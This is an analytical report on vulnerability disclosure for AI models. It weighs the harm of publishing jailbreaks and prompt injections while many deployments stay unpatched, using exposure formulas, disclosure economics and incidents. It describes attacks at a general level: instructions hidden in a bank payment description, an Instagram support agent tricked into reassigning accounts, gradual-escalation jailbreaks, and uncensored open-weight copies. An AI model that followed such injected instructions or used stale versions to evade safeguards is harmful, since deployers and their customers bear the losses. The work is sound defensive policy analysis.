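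The power to push updates made the biggest difference in both of the older cases. Nexus phones did better than other Android phones, and Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers without waiting for customers to learn about the attack. A model's host can likewise push a provider-side filter, but not new weights to an application pinned to a particular version. Mainline is a similar compromise, since Google updates some parts of Android directly and leaves others to the phone maker. Nobody can push updates to a model on a private server, so its users are in much the same position as the owners of cameras that Mirai infected, although a server's operator is more likely to know how to install an update.

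Most Android security updates require little more than a restart, but replacing a model means testing the whole application again. The WebView flaw is a better comparison than the average Android update because its fix also broke existing software. A quarter of devices were still vulnerable to it after two and a half years. Upgrades to new weights could be as slow where nothing forces them, while filters and bug fixes in serving software should spread faster.

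Old phones disappear as people buy new ones, and Thomas and his co-authors' figure of 1,100 days includes this effect. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 also lasted about three years, but then it ended for everyone, while the last 5% of Android devices stayed in use. Downloaded weights can last even longer because they don't wear out like a phone or camera. However, people may choose to replace them sooner because new models can do more, which is rarely why people buy a new security camera.

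The comparison with AI models is weakest on whether a fix works completely. A phone with the right update is safe from the flaw that update repairs, so Android devices can reasonably be divided into exposed and protected ones. The fix for the memory flaw in Ollama works the same way, but fixes for jailbreaks and prompt injections usually don't. If an attack succeeds in 60% of attempts on an old model and 20% on its replacement, a deployer who upgrades late misses that 40-point drop in the meantime, but deployers who upgraded on time are still partly exposed. Android's delay figures can therefore help estimate how long deployers will go without a fix, but not how much protection the fix would have given them.

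## Who is harmed when an old model stays in use

How much harm a late fix allows depends on whether the attacker needs a particular deployment or can use any copy of the model. Someone who wants an insurer to pay a false claim has to fool that insurer's assistant. If a thousand companies run the same unfixed model, each one that installs the fix removes a target for this kind of fraud. But someone who wants a model to write phishing emails can use any copy within reach, so fixing 999 of the thousand copies won't stop them if they can reach the last one.

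The false claim is an attack on a deployment, and it harms the deployer or its users. The phishing emails are misuse, in which the attacker is the person using the model and the victims are outsiders. NIST also lists misuse as a separate class of attack on generative AI, alongside evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

Jailbreaks are usually misuse. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker is typically the user. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attackers who get models to give users insecure code, says it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is.

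Users can attack deployments too. A thief who types messages to a bank's chatbot is a user, but needs that particular chatbot because no other has access to the bank's accounts. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an attacker could do the same harm with a different copy of the model than to ask whether the attacker is a user.

Who is harmed also affects who wants the fix. When someone attacks a deployment, the company that has to install the fix usually suffers if it doesn't. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the target of a cyberattack and its defender can be different organisations, since companies buy some of their protection from others. With misuse such as phishing, the person who receives the email has no say over the model that wrote it, and the person running the model doesn't want it fixed.

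### Six cases

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | Possible fix | What late patching changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of downloaded weights | The person running the model | Outsiders | New weights, which the attacker can ignore | Very little |
| Jailbreak of an old hosted snapshot | A customer of the host, or a user of an application | Mostly outsiders | A filter on the old snapshot, or its retirement | One unfixed snapshot is enough |
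| Prompt injection against a customer-service agent | A stranger or a customer | The deployer and its customers | Fewer permissions, a filter or new weights | Each unfixed agent is a separate target |
| Adversarial input to a phone's scam filter | A scammer | The phone's owner | New weights in a system or app update | Each unfixed phone is a separate target |
| Extraction of private data from an old derivative | Anyone who can query it | The people in the data | Withdrawing the model, or retraining without the data | One reachable copy of that derivative is enough |
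| Memory bug in self-hosted software | Anyone who can reach the server | The operator and its users | New serving software | Each unfixed server is a separate target |

### Attacks that need a particular deployment

Attackers stole more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through one AI agent, Meta's support assistant, which had access to them, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. They asked the assistant to attach a new email address to somebody else's account, and it sent the confirmation code to that address, as The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes. The abuse lasted for months, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication, a second check at login, protected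 anyone. The Decoder says attackers bypassed it, while Whittaker says the flaw affected accounts without it.

The cause is also disputed. The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection, but Meta blamed a piece of code separate from the AI tool.

According to The Decoder, Meta switched off the faulty functions on the evening of 29 May 2026, the day the takeovers of prominent accounts began. This protected every Instagram user at once, because Meta ran the only assistant that could change their accounts. If hundreds of shops had bought a similar agent and run it themselves, each would have had to switch off the functions itself, and its customers would have stayed exposed until it did.

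The shops might not have needed a better model. The Decoder recommends a fixed check before any irreversible step, such as a message to the email address already on file. A deployer that adds this check protects its customers from such takeovers even if it keeps the old model, so a delay in fixing the weights does less harm when the deployer has limited what the agent can do.

A stranger can also harm a customer by injecting instructions into text that the assistant reads. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41. The company sent €0.02 to a customer of the bank Bunq and hid instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. Blue41 sells such tests, and no criminal is known to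 have used this attack. A criminal would have to pay each target separately and could reach only customers of banks whose assistants still followed such instructions.

The phone case is the closest to the Android flaws. Suppose a phone has a small built-in model that flags scam messages, and a scammer finds a wording that gets past it. The phone's maker trains the model on that wording and sends out new weights, but only owners who install the update get the warning again. With other built-in models, the attacker can be the phone's user. If a model estimates the user's age before an adult website opens, a teenager needs only one phone that still runs the old model to get around the check.

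Data extraction is harder to classify. Suppose an insurer's fine-tuned model can be made to repeat parts of the claims it was trained on, including customers' medical histories. An attacker needs this particular model, because no other company's model learned from those claims. But one old copy is enough, and a later repair can't make the information private again. If the insurer has published the model, strangers may already have copies, including compressed ones, that no filter covers. A new extraction technique is therefore most dangerous when people have fine-tuned a model on private data and then shared it.

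The memory flaw in Ollama could harm people who never used the server. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) quotes a Cyera researcher who says engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code. All of those tools' output then passes through the server's memory, where an attacker could read source code or customers' contracts. Most operators are slow to install fixes for such flaws. For five earlier flaws, *Ollama in the Wild* found that at most 2.9% of the open addresses running a vulnerable version had upgraded in place by the end of the study.

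Lohn lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, including that attackers choose whom to strike and need only one success. Open Ollama servers reveal their version numbers, so criminals can skip the repaired ones and concentrate on the rest. The harm may therefore fall by less than the share of servers that get the fix. A scammer, by contrast, can't see which phones have the old filter and has to message everyone, so each updated phone makes the scam less profitable.

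### Version choice

Someone who misuses models can often choose among several versions, and will pick the least protected one that can do the job. Fixing 90% of the copies removes roughly 90% of the targets for an attack on deployments, but it may do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the attacker can move to one of the remaining 10%.

*JevBreak* (2026) shows how such a choice helps an attacker even when the newer version is better overall. It tested attacks on versions 1.13 and 1.14 of a system called JEV, using 981 test cases that both versions had answered correctly without an attack.

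| Result of the attack | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Succeeded on both versions | 251 |
| Succeeded only on the old version | 107 |
| Succeeded only on the new version | 57 |
| Failed on both versions | 566 |

The attacks succeeded in 36% of cases on the old version and 31% on the new one, so upgrading lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. An attacker who could try both versions in each case would have succeeded in 415 cases, or 42%. Leaving the old version available would therefore raise that attacker's success rate by 11 points. This assumes that the attacker can try again without being caught.

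*JevBreak* recommends repeating attack tests at every upgrade, because the new version failed in 57 cases that the old one had withstood. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found no consistent improvement in newer models, since the newest of its three models was the least robust to the two kinds of attack tested on all three. Deployers therefore can't assume that an old version is the least protected one, though it often is.

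Letting users choose an older version matters a lot for hosted models, because the host can otherwise respond quickly to new attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. The developer retrains them every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has found. Someone with a universal jailbreak might then get only a few useful answers before it stops working, because they also need time for the rest of their harmful project.

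That argument fails if the same person can switch to an older snapshot that the retraining doesn't cover, either by requesting it by name or by using an application that still runs on it. Suppose the insurer has pinned its public chatbot to that snapshot and hasn't limited the chatbot to insurance. A stranger could use the chatbot to get instructions for a crime, and the insurer might notice only a slightly higher bill. The host can prevent this by putting the filter on every snapshot it still offers, or by retiring the ones it doesn't want to protect.

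An old model may be too weak for an attacker's task, even if it readily complies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimates that open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability, so if a crime requires the newest hosted model's capabilities, fixing that model can prevent misuse for some months even while weaker copies remain vulnerable. Hosts can also close the accounts of people they catch, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded a copy. Fixing most copies helps least against misuse that an ordinary model can already support, such as writing phishing emails.

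### Why a new jailbreak adds little for people with open weights

A person who holds a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, so a newly published jailbreak gives them little they couldn't already get.

People without the skill to retrain a model can download one that someone else has changed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 terms in several languages and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories it found. It linked 12,360 of these to the removal of safeguards. About 3,500 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies of such models, and the rest held merged models or malicious datasets. These figures count repositories, and several repositories may contain the same model in different formats.

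The compressed copies also make uncensored models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deleted all the originals, thousands of smaller copies would remain, and these are the versions most people can run at home. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Many people who want an unrestricted model therefore don't need a jailbreak, published or not.

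For misuse, late patching matters least in open models, whose copies are hardest to recall. A new jailbreak can still do harm, because it may be the easiest way around a newly released open model's refusals until someone uploads an uncensored copy. Some jailbreaks also work on hosted models, where users can't retrain the weights and a fix does make a difference. Developers that publish a model's weights may do better to act before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data makes open models more robust against misuse, though it calls protections for open models immature overall.

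Late patching can matter a great deal when the deployer is the victim. An insurer that runs a downloaded model as its claims assistant won't remove the safeguards, so its copy is still worth attacking, and only the insurer can update it. A newly published way of hiding instructions in a claim could do the insurer real damage. Late patching of the same open weights may hardly matter when the user would remove the safeguards anyway.

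### Known attacks on deployments that had not updated

Few public incidents involve an AI deployment that had missed an available fix, and the well-documented ones concern software around the model, not the model's own behaviour. The clearest case is Langflow, a visual tool for building applications on language models. A flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run programs on it without logging in.

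BeyondMachines (2025) reports that Langflow 1.3.0, which fixed the flaw, came out on 31 March 2025 and that somebody published working attack code on 9 April. On 5 May CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* then described criminals who used published attack code to take over servers and install a program that floods websites with traffic. On some servers they also printed the stored settings, which can include passwords for other services.

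*Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) reported in July 2026 that criminals were still using the Langflow flaw, now to install a variant of BASHLITE, the botnet program that preceded Mirai. Langflow's developers had released the fix more than 15 months earlier. Censys had found only about 466 Langflow servers open to the internet in 2025, so even a small group of unfixed servers can attract criminals.

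Langflow's operators lost control of their servers, and the botnet could use them to attack outsiders' websites. This combines the two kinds of harm. Outsiders are among the victims, as in misuse, but a large flood takes many servers, so every operator who installs the fix weakens the botnet. Mirai worked the same way. Criminals can also use open Ollama servers to write spam, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity, as SentinelLABS points out. However, TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* attributes the abuse to operators who opened their servers to the internet, so this isn't an example of a missed fix.

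A second case involves LiteLLM, a program that passes a company's requests to several model providers and stores the keys to its accounts with them. Its developers disclosed a flaw in April 2026 and fixed it in version 1.83.7. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were using the flaw. At first an attacker seemed to need a valid LiteLLM key, but researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then showed that a second flaw, in a component LiteLLM relies on, made the key unnecessary. A deployer who had put off the update because only its own staff held keys could then be attacked by outsiders too.

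CISA gave no details of the attacks, so the number of victims is unclear. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reported in August that attackers had broken into LiteLLM servers, stolen login details and mined cryptocurrency on the machines. The security company Wiz saw similar attacks on decoy servers, along with some prompt injections, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Decoys show what attackers try, but they have no customers, so they can't be used to measure harm.

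Deployers may have very little time to update. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, less than 13 hours after its developers disclosed it. Few companies could test and install a new version that quickly, so even careful ones can update too late.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone using a jailbreak or prompt injection against an old model version after the developer had fixed it. The Instagram takeovers don't count, because they happened before Meta's fix. But the lack of reports isn't good evidence that such attacks don't happen. The public record of the Langflow flaw (GCVE, 2025) lists the affected versions, so an investigator can tell whether a hacked server was missing the fix. Jailbreaks rarely get such records, and hosts seldom announce which snapshots resist a particular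 one. Someone who receives a phishing email also can't tell which model wrote it.

Attackers may also have little need for old versions while they can still get past the safeguards of new ones by trying repeatedly. If that is the main reason they don't attack old versions more often, such attacks should become more common as the newest models get harder to break.

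## Calculating the harm from publishing before everyone has updated

A short calculation can estimate how many extra attacks publication causes while some deployments still lack a fix. It works for attacks such as a hidden instruction in an insurance claim, where each unfixed deployment is a separate target, but not for misuse that needs only one unfixed copy of the model.

### Counting the deployments still open

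Let N be the number of deployments that don't get the fix on the day it appears. Some of them never will, and f is their share. The others update gradually. Their half-life, h, is the time it takes half of them to update, so a quarter are still waiting after two half-lives and an eighth after three. The number of deployments still open t months after the fix is:

open(t) = N[f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)]

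Inside the brackets, f is constant. The term (1 − f) is the share that will eventually update, and 2^(−t/h) is the fraction of that share that has not yet updated after t months.

Judging by the Android figures from Thomas and colleagues, a half-life alone would probably be too optimistic. Half the phones of a given model had a new version within 30 days. If half of the remaining phones had updated every 30 days after that, 95% would have had it after about 130 days, but it took 324. Some owners were much slower than the rest, and f represents them only crudely.

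To estimate attacks, we add up the open deployments over time and multiply by the attack rate, a, which is the fraction of open deployments that attackers successfully attack each month. The sum is measured in deployment-months, so 100 servers that stay open for two months add 200. Over T months the two formulas are:

exposure = N[fT + (1 − f) × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))]

expected attacks = a × exposure

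The term with fT, for the deployments that never update, grows for as long as they stay in use. The other term levels off because deployers who do update wait an average of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, half-lives.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 deployments use a model when a researcher finds a new prompt injection. The host immediately protects 7,000 of them with a filter. The other 3,000 run their own copies. Of these, 20% will never update, and the rest update with a half-life of six months. Each month, attackers succeed against 1% of the deployments that are still vulnerable if nobody publishes the attack, since some attackers discover it themselves, and against 2% after publication.

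Over 24 months, the 600 deployments that never update contribute 600 × 24 = 14,400 deployment-months. The other 2,400 contribute about 19,480, for a total of about 33,880. An attack rate of 1% a month gives 339 attacks and a rate of 2% gives 678, so publishing on the day the fix ships adds 339. An embargo reduces this increase because the higher rate starts later and applies to fewer deployments.

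| When the researcher publishes | Deployments still open that day | Extra attacks up to 24 months after the fix | Extra attacks in the 24 months after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fix ships | 3,000 | 339 | 339 |
| 3 months later | 2,297 | 260 | 282 |
| 12 months later | 1,200 | 111 | 193 |

Waiting a year prevents two-thirds of the harm if we count attacks until 24 months after the fix (third column), but only 43% if we count them for 24 months after publication (last column). The third column includes only 12 months of attacks for a researcher who waits a year. It is fairer if attackers lose interest as the model gets old, while the last column is fairer if they stay interested for a fixed time after publication.

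The 600 deployments that never update account for 72 of the 111 extra attacks in the bottom row. An embargo of any length only delays the higher attack rate for these deployments, so it helps only those that shut down before publication.

An embargo would help even less if most of the tail never updated. This may be true of the vulnerable Ollama addresses, at most 2.9% of which had upgraded in place. If we set f to 0.97 and leave everything else unchanged, publishing on the day of the fix adds 706 attacks, while publishing a year later adds 700 over the following 24 months. This is an extreme case, because many of those addresses disappeared and their operators may have upgraded elsewhere.

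The host's central filter prevents more harm than any embargo in the table. If there had been no filter and all 10,000 deployments had updated like the 3,000, immediate publication would have added 1,129 attacks.

### When the fix works only partly

The calculation so far assumes that updated deployments are safe, which is wrong for most prompt injections. Suppose instead that updated deployments still suffer successful attacks at a third of the rate of those that haven't updated.

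Publication then also raises the number of attacks on fixed deployments, including the 7,000 behind the filter. Over 24 months it adds 1,026 attacks instead of 339. It would have added 800 of the 1,026 even if every deployment had received the fix on the first day, so late updating is responsible for only 226.

A weak fix therefore makes publication more harmful overall, but late updating accounts for a smaller share of that harm. If a jailbreak still partly works on the newest model, someone who wants to withhold it is mostly worried about the quality of the fix rather than how widely it has been distributed.

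### If publication makes people update sooner

Publishing an attack gives deployers a reason to hurry, and some may update who otherwise wouldn't have.

Suppose publication halves both the half-life, to three months, and the share that never updates, to 10%. Exposure over 24 months then falls from about 33,880 deployment-months to 18,840. At the attack rate of 2% after publication, this gives 377 attacks, compared with 339 if the researcher says nothing. Publication still adds 38 attacks, about a ninth of the earlier figure.

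Publication breaks even when the higher attack rate exactly cancels the shorter exposure:

break-even multiplier = exposure without publication / exposure with publication

In the example this is 33,880 / 18,840, or about 1.8. Publication prevents attacks overall if it multiplies the attack rate by less than 1.8, and causes more if it multiplies the rate by more than that. N appears in both exposures and cancels out, as does the original attack rate. The size of the tail therefore determines how much is at stake, but whether publication helps depends only on how much it raises the attack rate and how much it speeds up updating.

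Over two years, most of the benefit comes from faster updating by those who would have updated anyway. The break-even multiplier is 1.37 if publication halves only the half-life of updating, and 1.16 if it halves only the share that never updates. Over five years, halving the share that never updates gives the higher multiplier, because those deployments make up a growing part of the exposure.

The multiplier can mislead when the original rate is tiny. Suppose publication raises attackers' monthly success rate from one in 100,000 open deployments to one in 100. Over 24 months, we would expect 188 successful attacks with publication, even with the faster updating, and less than one without publication. If attackers would hardly ever find an attack themselves, no plausible increase in updating makes up for publishing it.

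### What economists assumed about updating

Security economists have studied this trade-off since the early 2000s, and their results depend heavily on what they assumed about the people who install patches. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) considers a researcher who discovers a flaw first and can either report it or say nothing. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a fix and an announcement together, and attackers break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Rescorla calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub.

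If the researcher says nothing, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p_r. Attackers then use it secretly for a while, at cost C_priv, until somebody notices. The flaw becomes public, and C_pub follows as well. Reporting the flaw reduces expected harm only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 91%. If they do the same amount of harm, the threshold is 50%.

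C_pub is large because owners update slowly. Rescorla noted that many machines stay vulnerable for months after a fix, though owners act faster when attackers are very active, as they did during the Code Red worm. But his calculation assumed the same rate of patching in both cases. If every machine updated at once, C_pub would be close to zero and disclosure would nearly always be worthwhile. Rescorla therefore recommended better patching, and wrote that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive.

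He then tried to estimate p_r from a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a program's stock of flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. At best, the data suggested that half the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no decline in the rate of discovery, in which case rediscovery would be rare.

Rescorla argued that even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, harm in the future counts for less than harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, secret attacks would have to raise the total harm by 12% before disclosure became worthwhile. At a rate of 12% a year, they would have to raise it by 52%. He found no clear net benefit from disclosure but thought the data too poor to prove that it was harmful.

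In an online discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found were very often ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied independent rediscovery enough to know. Nobody seems to have measured it for jailbreaks either. One reason to expect a high rate is that many people try to reword the same refused requests, but a string found by a long computer search may be much harder for a second person to find.

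Rescorla's threshold doesn't apply directly to AI attacks that a developer has already fixed. In his comparison, a researcher who says nothing leaves the vendor unaware of the flaw, so nobody gets a fix. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately can get it fixed and still withhold the details. This avoids some of the harm from publication, provided attackers can't work out the attack from the fix. Rescorla noted that attackers could often do this with ordinary software by studying the patch. A filter on a host's server gives them much less to study.

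*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, a hacker and users who differ in how much they benefit from updating and how much trouble it is for them. A vendor that releases an update also reveals the flaw, and users install the update only if the protection is worth the trouble. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, disclosure shows the hacker how to attack every user who decided not to update.

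By this reasoning, publishing prompt injections should do less harm than publishing flaws that take months to find. The many successful attacks in the public contest against AI agents suggest that finding a working injection takes little effort, but they don't show that attackers would soon find the particular one a researcher wants to publish.

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management*, also treated delay as a reasonable choice. In their model, a vendor decides how often to release patches and a firm decides how often to install them, each trying to keep its own costs down. Society does best if the two schedules match, but they may not match when each side decides alone. The vendor can sometimes solve this by paying part of the firm's cost. Making the vendor liable for damage does not by itself make the schedules match. In the calculation above, sharing costs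 would shorten the half-life even if no attack were published.

### The vendor's deadline

The exposure formula starts when a fix exists, so it leaves out a major argument for publishing, that the threat of publication makes vendors produce fixes sooner. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long a public body should let a vendor work on a patch before disclosing the flaw. They concluded that vendors left alone usually release patches later than would be best for society, and that a shorter protected period can make them release patches sooner.

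In one version of Arora and colleagues' model, the share of users who install a patch depends on its quality. They found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from the coordination centre CERT and the website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure speeds up the release of patches. This finding covers only vendors, and users may still take months to install the patches.

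In the invented example, all 10,000 deployments are vulnerable before the fix exists, and attackers succeed against 1% of them, or 100, every month. A deadline that gets the developer to finish the fix three months earlier prevents about 300 successful attacks, while publishing three months after the fix adds 260. The researcher's threat to publish would therefore prevent slightly more harm than publishing would cause. But if attackers aren't already using the attack before the fix exists, the developer's delay does little harm, so the deadline prevents little.

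*Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) says the security industry has converged on a 90-day period. That period normally begins when the researcher tells the vendor, whereas the three-month embargo in the example begins when the fix ships. If a developer needs all 90 days to write a fix, its customers have no time to install it before publication, as in the table's first row.

### How attack rates change after disclosure

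The example's doubling from 1% to 2% is a guess, and evidence from ordinary software suggests that the real increase varies greatly. Rescorla cites work by Browne and co-authors, who found that break-ins are fairly uncommon while only a description of a flaw is available but increase dramatically once someone releases a tool to exploit it. The size of the increase therefore depends on what the researcher publishes as well as when.

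Browne and co-authors also found that the total number of recorded attacks grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By this rule, half of the attacks in the first 24 months come in the first six. In the example, the share is 41% if updating stays slow and 56% if publication speeds it up, so assuming a constant attack rate on a shrinking number of deployments gives about the right pattern.

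Rescorla pointed out that the same pattern could also appear because attackers move on to newer flaws, and thought that both explanations probably played a part. If the move to newer flaws is the main cause, the deployments that never update are safer than the formula suggests. The long-running attacks on Langflow are a reason not to rely on this.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured attacks on flaws both before and after the flaws were disclosed. According to its abstract, a search through records of malicious files found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

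Rescorla expected C_priv to be small because he relied on an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month and thought heavy use would soon attract attention. Attackers used flaws secretly for 312 days on average, much longer than he supposed. But attacks rose so much after disclosure that the secret ones were few by comparison, which supports his view that C_pub is larger than C_priv.

The figure of 100,000 is a maximum, so it shouldn't be used as a typical value in the break-even formula. It is also relative to a very small initial number of attacks. Disclosure often brings a fix, an announcement and working attack code at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much each contributed. Still, the increase for many of the 18 flaws could have been thousands of times smaller and remained far above the break-even point of 1.8.

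*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) distinguishes better between methods of disclosure. It compares attacks on flaws that went through full disclosure, where the finder tells everyone, with attacks on those that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This supports giving the vendor a head start. But both groups of flaws were disclosed in some way, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the details had stayed secret after the fix.

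The attacks on Langflow and LMDeploy in 2025 and 2026 show how little time deployers now have. Attackers started on LMDeploy within 13 hours. The example's half-life is three months, about 170 times as long, even though it assumes that publication made people hurry. If most attacks come in the first days, faster updating over the following months prevents fewer of them than the calculation implies, and publication breaks even at a lower multiplier. But these are individual cases that became known because attackers moved quickly, and they don't show how much the attack rate rose.

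### The missing measurements for AI models

Almost every number in the calculation would have to come from ordinary software, because researchers haven't published the equivalent for attacks on AI models.

| Input | Closest measurement | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tail, N | Counts of open Ollama servers and of derivatives on Hugging Face | Neither counts all the deployments open to one attack |
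| Share that never updates, f | At most 2.9% of vulnerable open Ollama addresses upgraded in place | Addresses change, and the software updates separately from the weights |
| Half-life, h | 350 days for a new Android version to reach half of all devices | Replacing a model takes more testing than updating a phone |
| Time counted, T | 29 to 40 months between a snapshot's date and its shutdown at OpenAI | Downloaded copies have no shutdown date |
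| Attack rate without publication, a | None | Decoy servers record attempts but have no customers to harm |
| Rise in attacks after publication | Up to 100,000 times for 18 software flaws | It is a maximum, and jailbreaks may behave differently |
| Effect of publication on updating | Owners patched faster during the Code Red worm | They were reacting to a worm already spreading, not to a research paper |

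T is the only variable with figures that come directly from AI models, and those figures cover only hosted models. A hosted model's retirement date also changes f, because an application that never upgrades voluntarily counts as open only until that date.

Calculating the break-even multiplier requires fewer of these inputs than calculating the number of attacks, and a large host could probably measure the ones required. The host knows which snapshot each customer calls, so it could compare how quickly customers leave an old one after a researcher publishes an attack on it with how quickly they leave after an ordinary release. It could also search its logs for the attack in the weeks before and after publication. Not every attempt in the logs would be a successful attack, and the host would have to exclude researchers testing the published method. The results wouldn't apply to private servers.

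## Does late patching justify withholding attacks?

If one company can fix every copy of a model, publishing an attack after the fix does little harm. If thousands of copies stay unfixed, the same publication tells criminals how to attack them. The argument for withholding attacks on this ground runs as follows:

1. Publishing an attack leads more people to use it.
2. Publication improves security mainly by getting developers to write fixes and deployers to install them.
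3. Many AI deployments get fixes late or never.
4. Attackers can harm people through those deployments.
5. Those people would be safer if the researcher delayed publication or withheld the attack.
6. Publishing an attack on a widely copied model is therefore worth less than publishing one that a single provider can fix for everyone.

The conclusion only compares the value of publishing in two cases. Publishing an attack on a widely copied model could be worth less and still be worth doing. Anyone who wants researchers to withhold the attack must therefore also show that the harm of publishing exceeds the remaining benefits.

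Seger and colleagues make a similar argument about releasing model weights. They accept that openness has usually favoured defenders in ordinary software, but they tentatively expect it to favour attackers when the software is a highly capable AI model. This is partly because developers can't make sure that downstream users install improvements, and people who want to misuse a model have good reason not to install them. But a developer who keeps the weights private can avoid creating copies that miss later fixes, while a researcher who finds an attack has to deal with copies that already exist.

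### Would attackers find the attack anyway?

Publishing an attack does little to help attackers if they would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe found this argument among researchers who released language models after GPT-2. Rowan Zellers's team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat. Zellers argued that malicious people could easily build such a model and that secrecy protects nobody for long. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who reproduced GPT-2, wanted to show that a criminal could do the same. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse.

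These researchers were defending the release of models, but their point about rediscovery also applies to attacks. It is convincing for simple tricks. In 2024 Microsoft described a jailbreak called Crescendo. As Kumari summarises it in *Explained*, the user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a restricted topic. Many people would try that without reading about it, but they are much less likely to come up with a string that took a long computer search to find.

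Shevlane and Dafoe reply that we should consider everyone who might use an attack, not only the most capable. A government's hackers may well find a new prompt injection on their own, while a small-time fraudster probably won't. They add that many people can rebuild something from a research paper that they couldn't have come up with themselves.

Criminals also move quickly once they have a description. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a Rapid7 finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. The figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it doesn't show how many published flaws attackers ignored.

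A different version of the objection is that attackers may already have whatever the attack would give them. After the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* pointed out that less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes, so somebody looking for them didn't need the jailbreak. This is a good objection when the attacker wants the model's output and can get it elsewhere. It doesn't help the insurer from earlier sections, because a fraudster who wants a false claim paid needs wording that fools the insurer's own assistant.

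Publication is therefore most likely to increase attacks when the method is hard to invent, easy to copy, and aimed at a particular deployment.

### Benefits that don't depend on a fix

The security community usually argues that publicly reporting a flaw helps the people who must repair it more than it helps those who want to exploit it. Anthropic gives this argument to explain why it lets Fable 5 look for some software vulnerabilities. The US government similarly calls responsible disclosure "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. The argument for disclosure assumes that defenders can fix the flaws they learn about, so late patching weakens it.

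But deployers can protect themselves without new weights if they know about the weakness. If the insurer learns that hidden instructions in claims can make its assistant recommend payment, it can stop the assistant from approving anything, have an employee check the larger claims, or put its own filter in front of the model. Lent and colleagues similarly argue that because developers often can't remove AI flaws with a line of code, users need guidance to help them reduce the risk or knowingly accept it.

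One example is LAION-5B, a large public collection of images used for training. Its makers took it offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, but this did not change the models that other companies had already trained on it. Each company had to decide whether to retrain its model or accept the risk that the model would produce illegal images, and could make that decision only because the problem was public.

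People who run their own copies of a model also depend more on public research than hosts do, because they can use only the defences that somebody has shared, while a host can rely on a private filter. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it.

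Zhang's main complaint is that public research produces too few of these defences. Zhang found that 16 reviews of AI security cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security venues had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues were closer to even, with 332 and 297.

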